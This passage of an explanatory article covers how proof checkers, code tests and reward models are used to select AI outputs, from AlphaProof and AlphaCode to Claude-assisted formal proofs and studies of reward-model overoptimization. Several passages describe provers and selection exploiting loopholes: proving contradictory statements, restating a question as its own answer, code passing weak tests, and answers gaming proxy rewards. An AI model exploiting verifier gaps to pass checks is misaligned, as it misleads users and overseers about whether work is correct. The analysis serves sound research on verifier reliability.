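Many of these translations were wrong. Shortly before the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the translator correctly translated 60% of 50 past IMO problems on the first try. The errors do little harm in training, since a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove.

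In the main training phase, a scheduling program repeatedly picked a statement and chose at random whether AlphaProof should prove or disprove it. The scheduler favored new statements and those AlphaProof solved only some of the time, and it allowed a longer search after failures. Successful proofs and disproofs became training examples, and the researchers discarded the failed attempts. Ten percent of each training batch still came from Mathlib.

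### The search for a proof

AlphaProof doesn't write whole proofs and submit them. It builds a tree in which each node is a proof state, meaning a list of what is known and what remains to be shown, and each branch is a tactic. At a new state the network samples six tactics. Lean runs them immediately, and the search drops the invalid ones. The network also estimates how many steps remain. From a state s, the search next explores the tactic a with the largest value of

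Q(s,a) + c(s) π(a|s)^(1/τ) √(Σ N(s,b)) / (N(s,a) + 1),

where the sum runs over all tactics b available at s.

Q is larger when the proof seems closer to completion, with a value of 1 if one step seems to remain and about 0.61 if fifty do. N(s,a) counts how often the search has already tried the tactic, so the second term favors tactics tried less often, and c(s) sets that term's weight. The network's probability for the tactic is π(a|s), but Hubert and colleagues set τ to 200, which nearly cancels its effect. A tactic with probability 0.001 gets a factor of 0.97, and one with probability 0.5 gets 0.997. The network's preferences therefore influence the search mainly through which tactics the network samples.

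When a tactic splits a goal into parts that all need proof, the search prioritizes the part that looks hardest, because proving the easy parts is useless if the hard one can't be proved.

With a verifier that could judge every step, even the earlier 100-step answer would take little computation to find. Lean provides only part of that benefit because it checks whether a step is legal, not whether it brings the proof closer to completion. AlphaProof therefore depends on a learned estimate of how much of the proof remains. That estimate can be badly wrong, but the error only wastes time and cannot make Lean accept a false proof.

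### What more computation achieved

Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on 258 past IMO problems, leaving out geometry, and on 189 problems from the Putnam, an American competition for undergraduates. They measured computation in time on TPUs, Google's AI chips.

| Average computation per problem | Method | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | Search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
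| 12 TPU-hours | Search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days | Learning from variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days | Learning from variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Searching 360 times longer added 10 or 11 percentage points. For problems that remained unsolved, the researchers used a second method, test-time reinforcement learning. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the target problem, such as special cases, generalizations and possible intermediate results. AlphaProof then repeats its training loop on both the variants and the target. Each proof of an easier variant adjusts the network, and after enough of these proofs the network may be able to prove the target.

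This helped least in combinatorics, where the system solved only 20% of the IMO problems even with the largest compute budget, compared with 76% in number theory. At 500 TPU-days each, the 258 IMO problems took 129,000 TPU-days, more than the 80,000 used in the main training phase. Translating the practice problems had taken another 100,000.

These results required training as well as filtering. The fully trained system solved about 30% of the IMO problems with only 300 search steps per problem, and earlier versions of the same network couldn't match that even with far more search. The checker picked out proofs during the search and also supplied the examples used to train the network. Training on accepted outputs can produce gains separate from those of drawing more candidates.

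### The 2024 Olympiad

Google DeepMind froze AlphaProof before the release of the 2024 IMO problems, and experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Four of these required an answer as well as a proof ("find all functions such that..."). To find the answers, the team relied almost entirely on sampling and filtering. Gemini 1.5 Pro generated 500 candidate answers per problem, and the right one was always among them. AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each candidate. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to Problem 1 and 98% of those to Problem 2, but only 7% of those to Problem 6.

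AlphaProof then proved all three of these problems by learning from variants, taking two to three days on each. Only five contestants had solved Problem 6. The two combinatorics problems remained unsolved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving its translation, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). Together the systems scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal result one point below gold. Contestants get nine hours for all six problems, so the comparison favors the AI systems. Hubert and colleagues give the running time of the Olympiad proofs but not the number of chips, so nobody outside the company can work out how much computation the proofs took.

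### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he developed with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line, which limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spaced. The proof has about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

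Nobody can read the proof's 17 million lines, but readers only have to trust the statement at the end, which neither Alpöge nor Claude wrote. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had reported a formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis in Mathlib the year before. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta sin entenderla*, dozens of people compiled the files and got the same result, Comparator confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's statement, and every version of the kernel accepted the proof, including nanoda, which needed 28 minutes on 80 parallel threads. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two other checkers have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof.

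Much less is public about the search. Techno-Science reports that the work took about six weeks, and International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge used an internal version of Claude. Neither he nor Anthropic appears to have published the number of attempts or agents, so we can't tell whether the proof was a very rare success or something the model would produce again if asked.

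In a letter that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length on his blog, thezvi, Alpöge described how he and Claude divided the work. He had the idea of combining two techniques that had worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." He gave the example of a step that needed a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude proposed a chain of √X links for a sum of length X, which Alpöge thought would astonish other mathematicians.

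An expert chose the approach, so that choice can't be credited to sampling. Alpöge's timeline also begins with an OpenAI announcement on October 6 about a related technique, so he seems to have built on another company's work. Much of what Claude contributed presumably comes from a stronger base model, which would help even with a single attempt.

No one could have found such a proof by sampling it whole, either. In another Anthropic project, the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the work was split into many pieces. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines in 11 days and proved 30,300 intermediate theorems, about 430 lines for each. If every line were right with probability 0.999, independently of the others, a 430-line piece would succeed in 65% of attempts, while all 13 million lines would essentially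 never be right together. Splitting the proof makes sampling feasible, but somebody has to choose the pieces, and Lean doesn't check whether an intermediate theorem will be useful. The final proof used 29,500 of the 30,300, so the pieces were well chosen. However, Fermat's Last Theorem already had a published proof to follow, unlike the Riemann hypothesis.

### A search with known failures

An earlier attempt on the Riemann hypothesis is better documented. Live Science's *'This is what happened with Claude and me'* reports that in late July 2026 Jarred Sumner of Anthropic set an unreleased version of Claude to work on the problem. The model tried more than 600 approaches, and all failed. In August, Sumner and Claude turned to the easier problem of proving that some minimum share of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lies on the critical line. Mathematicians had known since 1989 that the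 share is at least 40%, and Claude's proof raised this bound to 67.25%. Lean FRO's timeline for 2026 lists new results on the zeta function whose Lean versions pass Comparator, and these very probably include Claude's proof.

The 600 failures are weak evidence that the model could not prove the hypothesis, because success may have been rare, as with GPT-5's failures on FrontierMath. Later attempts could also do better than earlier ones, since a model with a record of its earlier mistakes can avoid repeating them. The eventual success on the easier problem depended on a change of goal that could not have come from a proof checker.

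Youness Lamzouri, a mathematician at the University of Lorraine, gave up on Claude's argument after a couple of hours. He then read the papers it drew on and found a much simpler proof of the same 67.25% result. A checker that only accepts or rejects proofs accepts both ugly and elegant ones if they are correct, so selecting the elegant ones requires another way to rank the accepted proofs.

Live Science also reports that OpenAI used around 10,000 agents for its proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, but that number doesn't show how often such attempts succeed. Adamczewski and Bloom complain that announced solutions are "a numerator without a denominator", because companies rarely disclose the problems on which their systems failed. Their own benchmark counts failures too. It consists of 68 open conjectures in Lean, mostly from Paul Erdős, a 20th-century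 mathematician who posed many problems. Bloom picked them as the most difficult and interesting ones still open in August 2026. Five AI models got one attempt at each, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures (3%), and the other four models resolved none. These results don't show how much coverage would rise with a thousand attempts at each conjecture.

### Screening proofs in ordinary language

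Most mathematicians still write proofs in prose, and even experts take a long time to check them. According to Xataka, after four years a panel of twelve referees was only "99% sure" that the 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, was right. Its author then spent more than a decade leading a project to check it by computer.

A language model can read prose proofs faster than any human referee, but it makes mistakes. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that ran 700 open Erdős conjectures through such a verifier and then had human experts evaluate what remained. The project classed 13 conjectures as addressed, eight with solutions already in the literature and five with seemingly novel ones. The other 687 dropped out at one of these two stages. These totals don't give the verifier's error rate, because that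 depends on how many of the 687 it had passed on to the experts.

Experts' time limits how many proofs they can check. In one round of First Proof, a test on unpublished research problems, thirty referees assessed 39 AI submissions, with two or three referees on each. Drawing ten times as many candidates would have required roughly three hundred referees, or a weaker filter to discard most of the proofs first. With Lean, ten times as many candidates need only ten times as much computing.

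Adamczewski and Bloom also describe a search by Tsoukalas and colleagues that used Lean in this way. Their agent attempted all 353 formal statements of Erdős problems then available in a public collection and resolved nine. The success rate is similar to the 13 out of 700, but the two sets of problems differ, so this doesn't show which method finds more. Unlike the search of 700 problems, this one didn't need people to referee its proofs, though somebody still had to work out what the nine proofs had proved.

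### Proofs of the wrong statement

The nine statements came from seven Erdős problems, and the agent's proofs unambiguously resolved only four of those problems. Whether they resolved a fifth depends on what Erdős meant by "density". The last two remain open because the agent settled only parts of one and a variant of the other. All nine proofs were correct, but proving a formal statement answers the original question only if the statement means the same thing as the question.

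Machine translation makes such mismatches more common. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 12 candies are shared out, four to each child, and the problem is to find the number of children. The translation left out the four-candy condition and required only a number that divides 12, so Lean accepted proofs of both the correct answer, 3, and a wrong one, 6.

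If a problem has only one answer and Lean accepts proofs of two different answers, the translation into Lean must be wrong. On 626 competition problems, a test based on this found errors in 1.8% of the translations by GPT-5.6 Sol and at least 6.1% of those by open models. The true error rates are higher, since the test misses any mistranslation for which the prover doesn't find a second answer.

Even a low rate of mistranslation can make most accepted proofs worthless when the real problems are hard. Suppose 2% of a set of open problems are accidentally translated into wrong statements that are easy to prove, and a system can prove only 1% of the others. Out of a thousand problems, the kernel would correctly accept about 30 proofs, but about 20 of them would prove the wrong statement. Hubert and colleagues had to correct a widely used benchmark, miniF2F, because some of its statements had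 contradictory assumptions. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a prover could "solve" those problems without doing any of the intended mathematics.

The prover can exploit a different loophole when it is allowed to supply the answer itself. If a problem asks for all real numbers x with x² = 4, the prover can answer "the set of all real x with x² = 4", and Lean will accept the proof. Lin and colleagues therefore let their prover add its own answer only when the candidate answers are all whole numbers or decimals, and the added answer must also be a whole number or decimal.

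The remedy is for people to check the statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof. Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis was public well before the proof, and experts had examined it. Bloom reviewed every machine-translated conjecture in the benchmark himself. This works for one famous theorem or a few dozen conjectures, but nobody could do it for 80 million statements.

### Problems without a formal statement

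Lean can't help with a problem until someone has stated it in Lean. AlphaProof didn't attempt the geometry problem at the 2024 Olympiad because Mathlib lacked some necessary concepts, such as incircles. One of the combinatorics problems it failed to solve was so awkward to express that the experts hadn't translated it by the end of the first day. Seventeen of the Erdős problems that Bloom selected had no formal statement in the public collection.

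Even with a formal statement to prove, a model may need well-known results that nobody has added to Mathlib, and it then has to prove those in Lean as well. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that this can take more work than the new argument, so a low score on their benchmark may substantially understate a model's mathematical ability. In rare cases, a conjecture can be independent of Lean's axioms, so neither it nor its negation has a proof for sampling to find.

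Some problems ask for an object, such as a graph with certain properties, and a program written for the problem can test candidates without a formal proof. AlphaEvolve's mathematical results come from problems of this kind. But people have to write each program, and they make mistakes. In July 2026, the organizers of one benchmark of open problems withdrew two problems because the checking programs could not recognize correct solutions reliably enough.

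## Program code, where tests let some errors through

Programmers usually check code by running it on test inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. Lean checks every step of a proof, but a test suite covers only some of the inputs a program might receive, so a wrong program can pass. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) describe a short programming problem from HumanEval that asks for a function returning the positive numbers in a list. One model's program returned them but cut off everything after the decimal point, turning 2.5 into 2. It passed because the tests contained only whole numbers.

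### AlphaCode's million programs per problem

In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), Li, Choi and colleagues at DeepMind applied sampling and filtering to programming contests. They tested their system, AlphaCode, on problems from Codeforces, a website that holds weekly contests. Contestants get a description of each problem with one or two worked examples, and the website runs every program they submit on hidden tests. Failed submissions bring a penalty, so the researchers limited AlphaCode to ten submissions per problem, however many programs it generated.

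Li and colleagues first trained AlphaCode on 715 gigabytes of public code, then on programs that people had submitted to contests. Only 27% of the C++ contest programs and 47% of the Python ones were correct. The researchers kept the wrong programs but labeled each program as correct or incorrect, and when sampling they always asked for a correct one. AlphaCode therefore didn't have to imitate the whole training distribution, even before any selection. In a smaller version of the model, the labels and a related training task raised the share of problems solved from 6.8% to 10.6% with 1,000 samples per problem, but only from 22.4% to 23.2% with a million.

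For each problem, AlphaCode generated up to a million programs, half in Python and half in C++. Li and colleagues put random topic tags and difficulty ratings in the prompt to make the programs more varied. They then ran every program on the problem's worked examples, which eliminated more than 99% of them. The largest model produced no passing program on about 8% of problems and thousands on many others.

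Picking ten programs at random from thousands would waste submissions on programs that do the same thing. Li and colleagues therefore trained a second model to write new test inputs, ran the remaining programs on them, and grouped the programs whose outputs all matched. They didn't know the correct outputs, and some of the inputs were invalid, but comparing outputs could still reveal which programs behaved differently. AlphaCode submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest group. Li and colleagues suggest this works because correct programs tend to behave alike, while incorrect ones can be wrong in many ways.

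On 117 problems newer than any of the training data, AlphaCode solved 21.0% with 1,000 samples per problem and 34.2% with a million. Without the grouping step, it solved 31.8% with a million samples. When Li and colleagues submitted ten random programs without any filtering, extra samples made no difference. With a perfect selection method, AlphaCode would have solved many more problems.

Li and colleagues also simulated AlphaCode's entry in ten contests from December 2021, each with more than 5,000 participants. On average it ranked in the top 54.3%, slightly below the middle. Its estimated rating of 1238 put it in the top 28% of users who had competed in the previous six months. Selection therefore raised AlphaCode far above its typical output, but only to about the level of the ordinary contestants whose code it had learned from.

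### Programming contests in 2025 and 2026

AI systems now beat the best human programmers in contests. In 2025, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the ICPC World Finals, a contest for university teams, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). Twelve of the world's best competitive programmers competed in Tokyo at the 2026 AtCoder World Tour Finals. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that an OpenAI system solved all five algorithm problems, including two that no human solved, and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. OpenAI also won the contest's other division, open-ended optimization, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

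The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a contest for high school students. Vals AI's *IOI* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad problems, listed GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 100% in late October 2026.

Much of this progress comes from stronger base models, but sampling and selection still contribute. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA system run unofficially during IOI 2026, within the contestants' time and submission limits. The system scored 535.4 points out of 600, while the best human scored 498.27. It used up to 760 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips, so its resources were not equal to the contestants'.

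The standard version of their method generates 200 programs for a problem and submits ten that differ from one another. The IOI gives partial credit for solving easier versions of a problem, and the system uses these scores to guide the next 200. After five rounds, it has used all 50 submissions the rules allow.

Their results on the 2025 problems show that selection can matter a lot. The larger of their two models averaged 304 points with one program per problem. Submitting 200 per problem would have scored 505. But when the system chose ten of the 200 without seeing any scores, it scored 344, which is only about a fifth of the possible gain. After five rounds of feedback from the official tests, it reached 502.

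### The precision ceiling

Outside contests, there is usually no official judge, and the user wants a single program. As before, let p be pass@1. Let t be the probability that the tests accept a correct program, and f the probability that they accept an incorrect one. A sampled program is correct and passes the tests with probability a = tp. It passes, whether or not it is correct, with probability s = a + f(1 − p).

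Suppose we draw up to N programs and return the first one that passes. The chance that k − 1 programs fail the tests and the next one is right and passes is (1 − s)^(k−1) a. Adding these chances for every k from 1 to N gives the probability of success:

(a/s) (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The part in parentheses is the chance that at least one program passes, which approaches 1 as N grows. The fraction a/s, the share of accepted programs that are correct, doesn't depend on N, so it is a precision ceiling however many programs we draw. Iyengar proves that the same formula holds when we draw all N programs and pick one at random from those that pass.

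The table assumes tests that accept every right program (t = 1) and 2% of wrong ones (f = 0.02).

| Draws (N) | Coverage, p = 0.01 | Success, p = 0.01 | Coverage, p = 0.3 | Success, p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.8% | 97.2% | 93.3% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 31.9% | 100% | 95.5% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 33.6% | 100% | 95.5% |

With p = 0.01, the ceiling on the share of passing programs that are correct is 0.01/0.0298, or about 34%. With p = 0.3, it is 0.3/0.314, or about 96%. The tests pass 2% of wrong programs in both cases, but the weaker model writes 99 wrong programs for every right one, so about two wrong programs pass for each right one.

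Among accepted programs, the ratio of right to wrong is p/(1 − p) multiplied by t/f. The tests in the table multiply the model's own ratio by 50. To reach a 95% ceiling with p = 0.01, they would have to multiply it by almost 1,900, which means accepting only about one wrong program in 1,900. Rejecting half of the right programs lowers the ceiling as much as accepting twice as many wrong ones. But with a verifier that has f = 0, such as Lean, rejecting right answers only increases the number of draws needed.

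The ceiling matters less with fewer draws. Iyengar shows that false positives can lower the success rate by at most N × f, where N is the number of draws and f is the false-positive rate. With 100 draws and f = 0.0001, they lower it by at most one percentage point.

Submitting several programs also helps. If 34% of accepted programs are right, ten random picks from a large pool of them include a right one about 98% of the time. AlphaCode benefited from this, but only because the contest's hidden tests then identified the right program. A user who receives ten programs must work out which one to trust.

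Tests only accept or reject a program, so sampling more programs after the first acceptance adds nothing. Iyengar simulated how much computation stopping there could save, using success and acceptance rates measured on CodeContests with the tests in the problem statements as the verifier. Stopping at the first accepted program saved between 5% and 25% of the computation without noticeably changing the success rate. Using the saved computation on unsolved problems raised the success rate by about half a percentage point.

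A benchmark's ceiling is the average of the ceilings on its problems, which can differ widely. When Iyengar ran 80,403 CodeContests programs on those tests, the tests accepted no wrong programs on most problems but accepted many on a few. Drawing more samples can keep helping on the well-tested problems long after it has stopped helping on the others.

### Why weaker models have lower ceilings

In a paper revised for the 2026 machine learning conference ICLR, Stroebl and colleagues measured the ceiling for a range of models. They drew at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem from each model and used the benchmark's original tests, about eight per problem, as the verifier. They then used HumanEval+, a version with many more tests, to decide which accepted programs were correct. They repeated the experiment on MBPP, another set of simple programming problems with an extended version, with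 50 programs per problem.

The weaker a model was on single attempts, the larger the share of its accepted programs that turned out to be wrong. The relationship was close to a straight line across several families of models. Several of the weaker models had ceilings below the success rate of a single attempt by GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model in mid-2024. In general, a weak model can never match one attempt by a strong model if

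P(strong model is right) > P(weak model is right, given that its program passes).

The right side is the weak model's precision ceiling, so more computing power cannot reverse the inequality. The comparison averages over a whole benchmark with a particular set of tests, so the weak model could still do better on individual problems. The effect came mainly from problems with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval problems analyzed, fewer than 90% of accepted programs were correct.

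Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the problems less well and write fragile code that passes because of gaps in the tests. A simpler explanation is that, in the formula, a lower p lowers the ceiling even if the tests catch every model's wrong programs at the same rate.

Iyengar's reanalysis of their data supports this simpler explanation. Iyengar measured f, the share of a model's wrong programs that pass the original tests, and found it was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and 31% for GPT-4o. Across 17 models, f rose with ability, with a rank correlation of 0.97. The result was similar for ten models on MBPP.

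Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which falls as models improve, while Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, which rises. Both trends can hold at once. For example, if a weak model solves 5% of problems and has Vicuna's f of 1.5%, and a strong one solves 85% and has GPT-4o's f of 31%, their ceilings are 78% and 95%, assuming every problem is equally hard. The tests accept the weak model's wrong programs about one-twentieth as often, but it writes so many more of them that its ceiling is below even the 85% the strong model reaches on a single attempt.

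A strong model's wrong programs probably pass tests more often than a weak model's because they are nearly right and fail only on unusual inputs. A test suite that was strict enough for last year's model may therefore miss a larger share of a new model's errors.

Some verifiers give a score instead of a pass or a fail, and the user chooses the minimum score for accepting a candidate. Iyengar tested 19 reward models on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. With a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted wrong answers from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 more often than wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter version. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often, about as many as chance would produce.

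The reward models generally gave higher scores to the larger model's answers, right or wrong, so a fixed threshold was too lenient for that model. Such a verifier needs a new threshold when the base model changes. Pass-or-fail tests have no threshold, so the only remedy is to change the tests.

### When a wrong program does harm

So far, a wrong program has counted the same as no program. In practice it can be much worse, because a programmer may deploy its bug instead of writing the code by hand. Stroebl and colleagues gave one point for a correct program and zero for no program, and subtracted points for a false positive, meaning a wrong program that passes the tests. They then calculated the average score for different limits on the number of attempts, returning the first program that passed.

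Extra attempts never lower the expected score if false positives carry no penalty, but with a penalty the score can rise at first and then fall. When the penalty was four points per false positive, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the comparison. With a large enough penalty, it was best not to use the model at all.

The score falls because problems differ in difficulty. On any one problem, a program that passes on the tenth attempt is as likely to be right as one that passes on the first. But the problems still unsolved after nine attempts are mostly hard ones, where wrong programs are more common.

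Stroebl and colleagues built a simple model of this using figures measured for Llama 3.1 8B. In it, 58% of problems are easy, and Llama solves them 87% of the time. The rest are hard, and it solves them 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the incorrect ones. The table is calculated from these figures, with a penalty of one point for each false positive.

| Attempt | Chance of returning a right program | Chance of returning a wrong program | Share of returned programs that are right | Change in average score |
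|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 84% | +0.449 |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% | 58% | +0.023 |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% | 42% | −0.011 |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.5% | 38% | −0.010 |

Two attempts are best here. One is best if the penalty is two points, and none if it is above about five.

These limits apply to the rule of returning the first program that passes, not to sampling in general. In the same model, about 90% of programs pass on easy problems and 35% on hard ones. We could therefore draw ten programs and return a passing one only if at least seven pass. With a penalty of four points, this rule scores 0.45 on average, compared with 0.12 for the best limit under the original rule. Even with a penalty of ten points, it scores 0.28, whereas the original rule does best by making no attempts. Real problems don't divide so neatly into easy and hard, although Stroebl and colleagues found that most were one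 or the other for a given model. Extra samples can therefore be valuable even when errors carry a large penalty, provided we use them to decide whether to answer.

The best number of attempts also varied between models, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share of false positives rose steeply with the number of attempts. For the Code Llama models it rose slowly, which made many more attempts worthwhile when the penalty for a false positive was small. They also did not estimate how large that penalty is in any real use. It is presumably low for a throwaway script and very high for software that protects bank accounts.

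False positives, the programs that passed only the original tests, were also worse code in other ways. Stroebl and colleagues asked the models to follow rules about naming, line length and comments, and false positives broke these rules more often than correct programs did.

### How much better tests help

The obvious remedy is to write better tests. In the earlier example with p = 0.01, cutting f from 2% to 0.2% raises the ceiling from 34% to 83%, and cutting it to 0.02% raises it to 98%. Stroebl and colleagues agree, and conclude that building accurate verifiers deserves to be its own research field.

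Li and colleagues had already shown how much tests can be improved. The CodeContests problems they first collected had about 12 tests each. They drew a million programs per problem from one of their models, picked 50 problems that it had apparently solved, and read one accepted program for each. Of these programs, 62% were wrong. They then created more tests by making small random changes to existing inputs, keeping a new input only if 30 correct programs all gave the same output. They also dropped problems that still had too few tests. With about 200 tests per problem, only 4% of accepted programs (two out of 50) were wrong, though another 42% were right but too slow for the contest's time limits.

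This method needs correct programs to supply the expected outputs, and nobody has those for a new problem. AlphaCode's own test inputs had no expected outputs, so it could use them only to group programs. A language model can also write expected outputs, but it may get some wrong, and those tests would then reject correct programs. Stroebl and colleagues used only tests written by people and left open how their results would change with tests written by models. More tests don't guarantee a lower f either, because many of them may check the same thing.

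The NVIDIA system used generated tests at IOI 2026. In its last round, it produced 1,000 programs per problem instead of 200. The model also wrote programs that generated 100 valid test inputs, and a script that ranked the candidates by their results on these inputs. The system then submitted the ten highest-ranked candidates. It scored 535.4 points, 13.7 more than the average of five later runs with the standard method. Those runs ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so the difference could easily be luck. The last round also had five times as many candidates, so even a clear improvement could not be credited to the tests alone.

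Iyengar provides clearer evidence, though for mathematics and science questions rather than code. Weaver is a verifier that combines many weaker verifiers into a single score. On MATH-500, the answer with the highest Weaver score was right 86% to 93% of the time, depending on the number of candidates, compared with about 81% when language models judged the answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the answer with the highest Weaver score was right only about 43% of the time, below the 46% to 49% from asking a single judging model once. A verifier that raises the success rate on one kind of problem can therefore lower it on another, so it needs testing on the problems people will use it for.

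## Reward models, where too much selection makes answers worse

When a reward model selects the answer, any new candidate can score higher and replace the current winner, whereas drawing more programs changes nothing once one has passed its tests. If the reward model badly overrates some wrong answers, drawing more candidates makes it more likely that one of those wrong answers wins. The true quality of the selected answer can then fall while its score keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimization.

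### A verifier for grade-school mathematics

An early example is *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), the OpenAI paper that introduced GSM8K. The researchers trained the language model GPT-3 further on 7,500 problems with written solutions, then had it write 100 new solutions to each problem. They labeled every solution right or wrong by its final answer and trained a second copy of GPT-3, the verifier, to predict the label. On a new problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions and the verifier picked the one it rated most likely to be right.

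A 6-billion-parameter model using this method slightly beat a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model that had the same training but no verifier, so the verifier helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. According to OpenAI's summary, the system was nearly twice as accurate as GPT-3 without a verifier. On one test, it solved 55% of the problems, while a small sample of children aged 9 to 12 solved 60%.

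The verifier gave no benefit when it was trained on too few problems, and Cobbe and colleagues suspect that it memorized final answers instead of learning to recognize sound reasoning. They also had to stop training the solution-writing model early. Further training kept improving its single attempts, but coverage with 100 samples fell sharply because its solutions became too alike.

For the 6-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose up to about 400 solutions per problem and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues concluded that a larger search eventually finds wrong solutions that get very high scores from the verifier. The verifier's judgment also seems to have been fairly shallow. A verifier much smaller than the solution-writing model still worked well, which led them to suspect that it relied on rough cues. In its training data, they also labeled a solution correct if it reached the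 right number through bad reasoning.

They settled on 100 solutions, which gave most of the benefit with a modest amount of computation. They also found that a vote among the top-ranked solutions did better than taking the highest-ranked one. The best number to include in the vote was three to five out of 100 solutions, and about 30 out of 3,200. One overrated solution can't win such a vote unless other top-ranked solutions reach the same wrong answer.

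### A formula for the rise and fall

Measuring overoptimization precisely requires knowing the true quality of a huge number of answers, and human ratings are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true quality. They used this model to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these comparisons. A separate language model wrote candidate answers, a proxy picked the one it scored highest, and the gold model scored that answer.

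Gao and colleagues measured the strength of selection by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the base model. By the formula given earlier, d is about 1.9 for a hundred draws and 2.9 for ten thousand. They found that the average gold score of the winners follows

R(d) = d(α − βd).

R is measured from the base model's average, in standard deviations of the gold score. α is the initial rate at which quality rises, and β determines how soon the reward model's errors cancel the gains. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The gain falls back to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak.

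If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at one standard deviation when d = 2, or about 150 draws. A perfect verifier would gain about 2.6 standard deviations from the same draws if the gold scores followed a bell curve. With the reward model, the gain falls to 0.66 at 60,000 draws and to zero at about 24 million. If a better reward model lowers β to 0.2, the best number of draws rises to about 1,400, but the peak gain rises only to 1.25. A slightly better reward model can therefore make many more draws worthwhile without adding much quality.

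Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws. They then tested it with up to 60,000, and it predicted the new results well.

Larger reward models had a smaller β and higher peaks. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons helped. Training on 8,000 different comparisons improved the results considerably, but training four times on the same 2,000 did not improve them at all.

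Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes of base model, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model gained less from selection because its answers were better to begin with, but answers from both were best at nearly the same KL divergence.

They also used the proxies for reinforcement learning, which trains the model itself to produce higher-scoring outputs. With this method, the gold score followed d(α − β log d), with different constants, and took far more KL divergence both to rise and to fall. The same KL divergence can therefore be safe with one method and too much with another.

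These curves average over many prompts, and a single prompt can behave quite differently. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy with ten draws picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With a hundred draws it picked an answer about a tornado, which scored −0.34. With 30,000 it picked one about a pothole, which had the highest gold score of all, 0.55.

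Most people would say the sponge is the right answer, so the gold model makes mistakes too. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment does not measure any gap between the gold scores and what people want. The gold and proxy models were all versions of GPT-3 and may share errors that human judges would not make. Overoptimization against human judgment could therefore be worse than these curves suggest.

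### Why random errors are not enough

Random noise in the scores makes selection less effective, but it doesn't have to make answers worse. Suppose a candidate's score is its true quality X plus independent noise Z, and both follow bell curves with mean zero. The expected quality of a candidate with score s is then

s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

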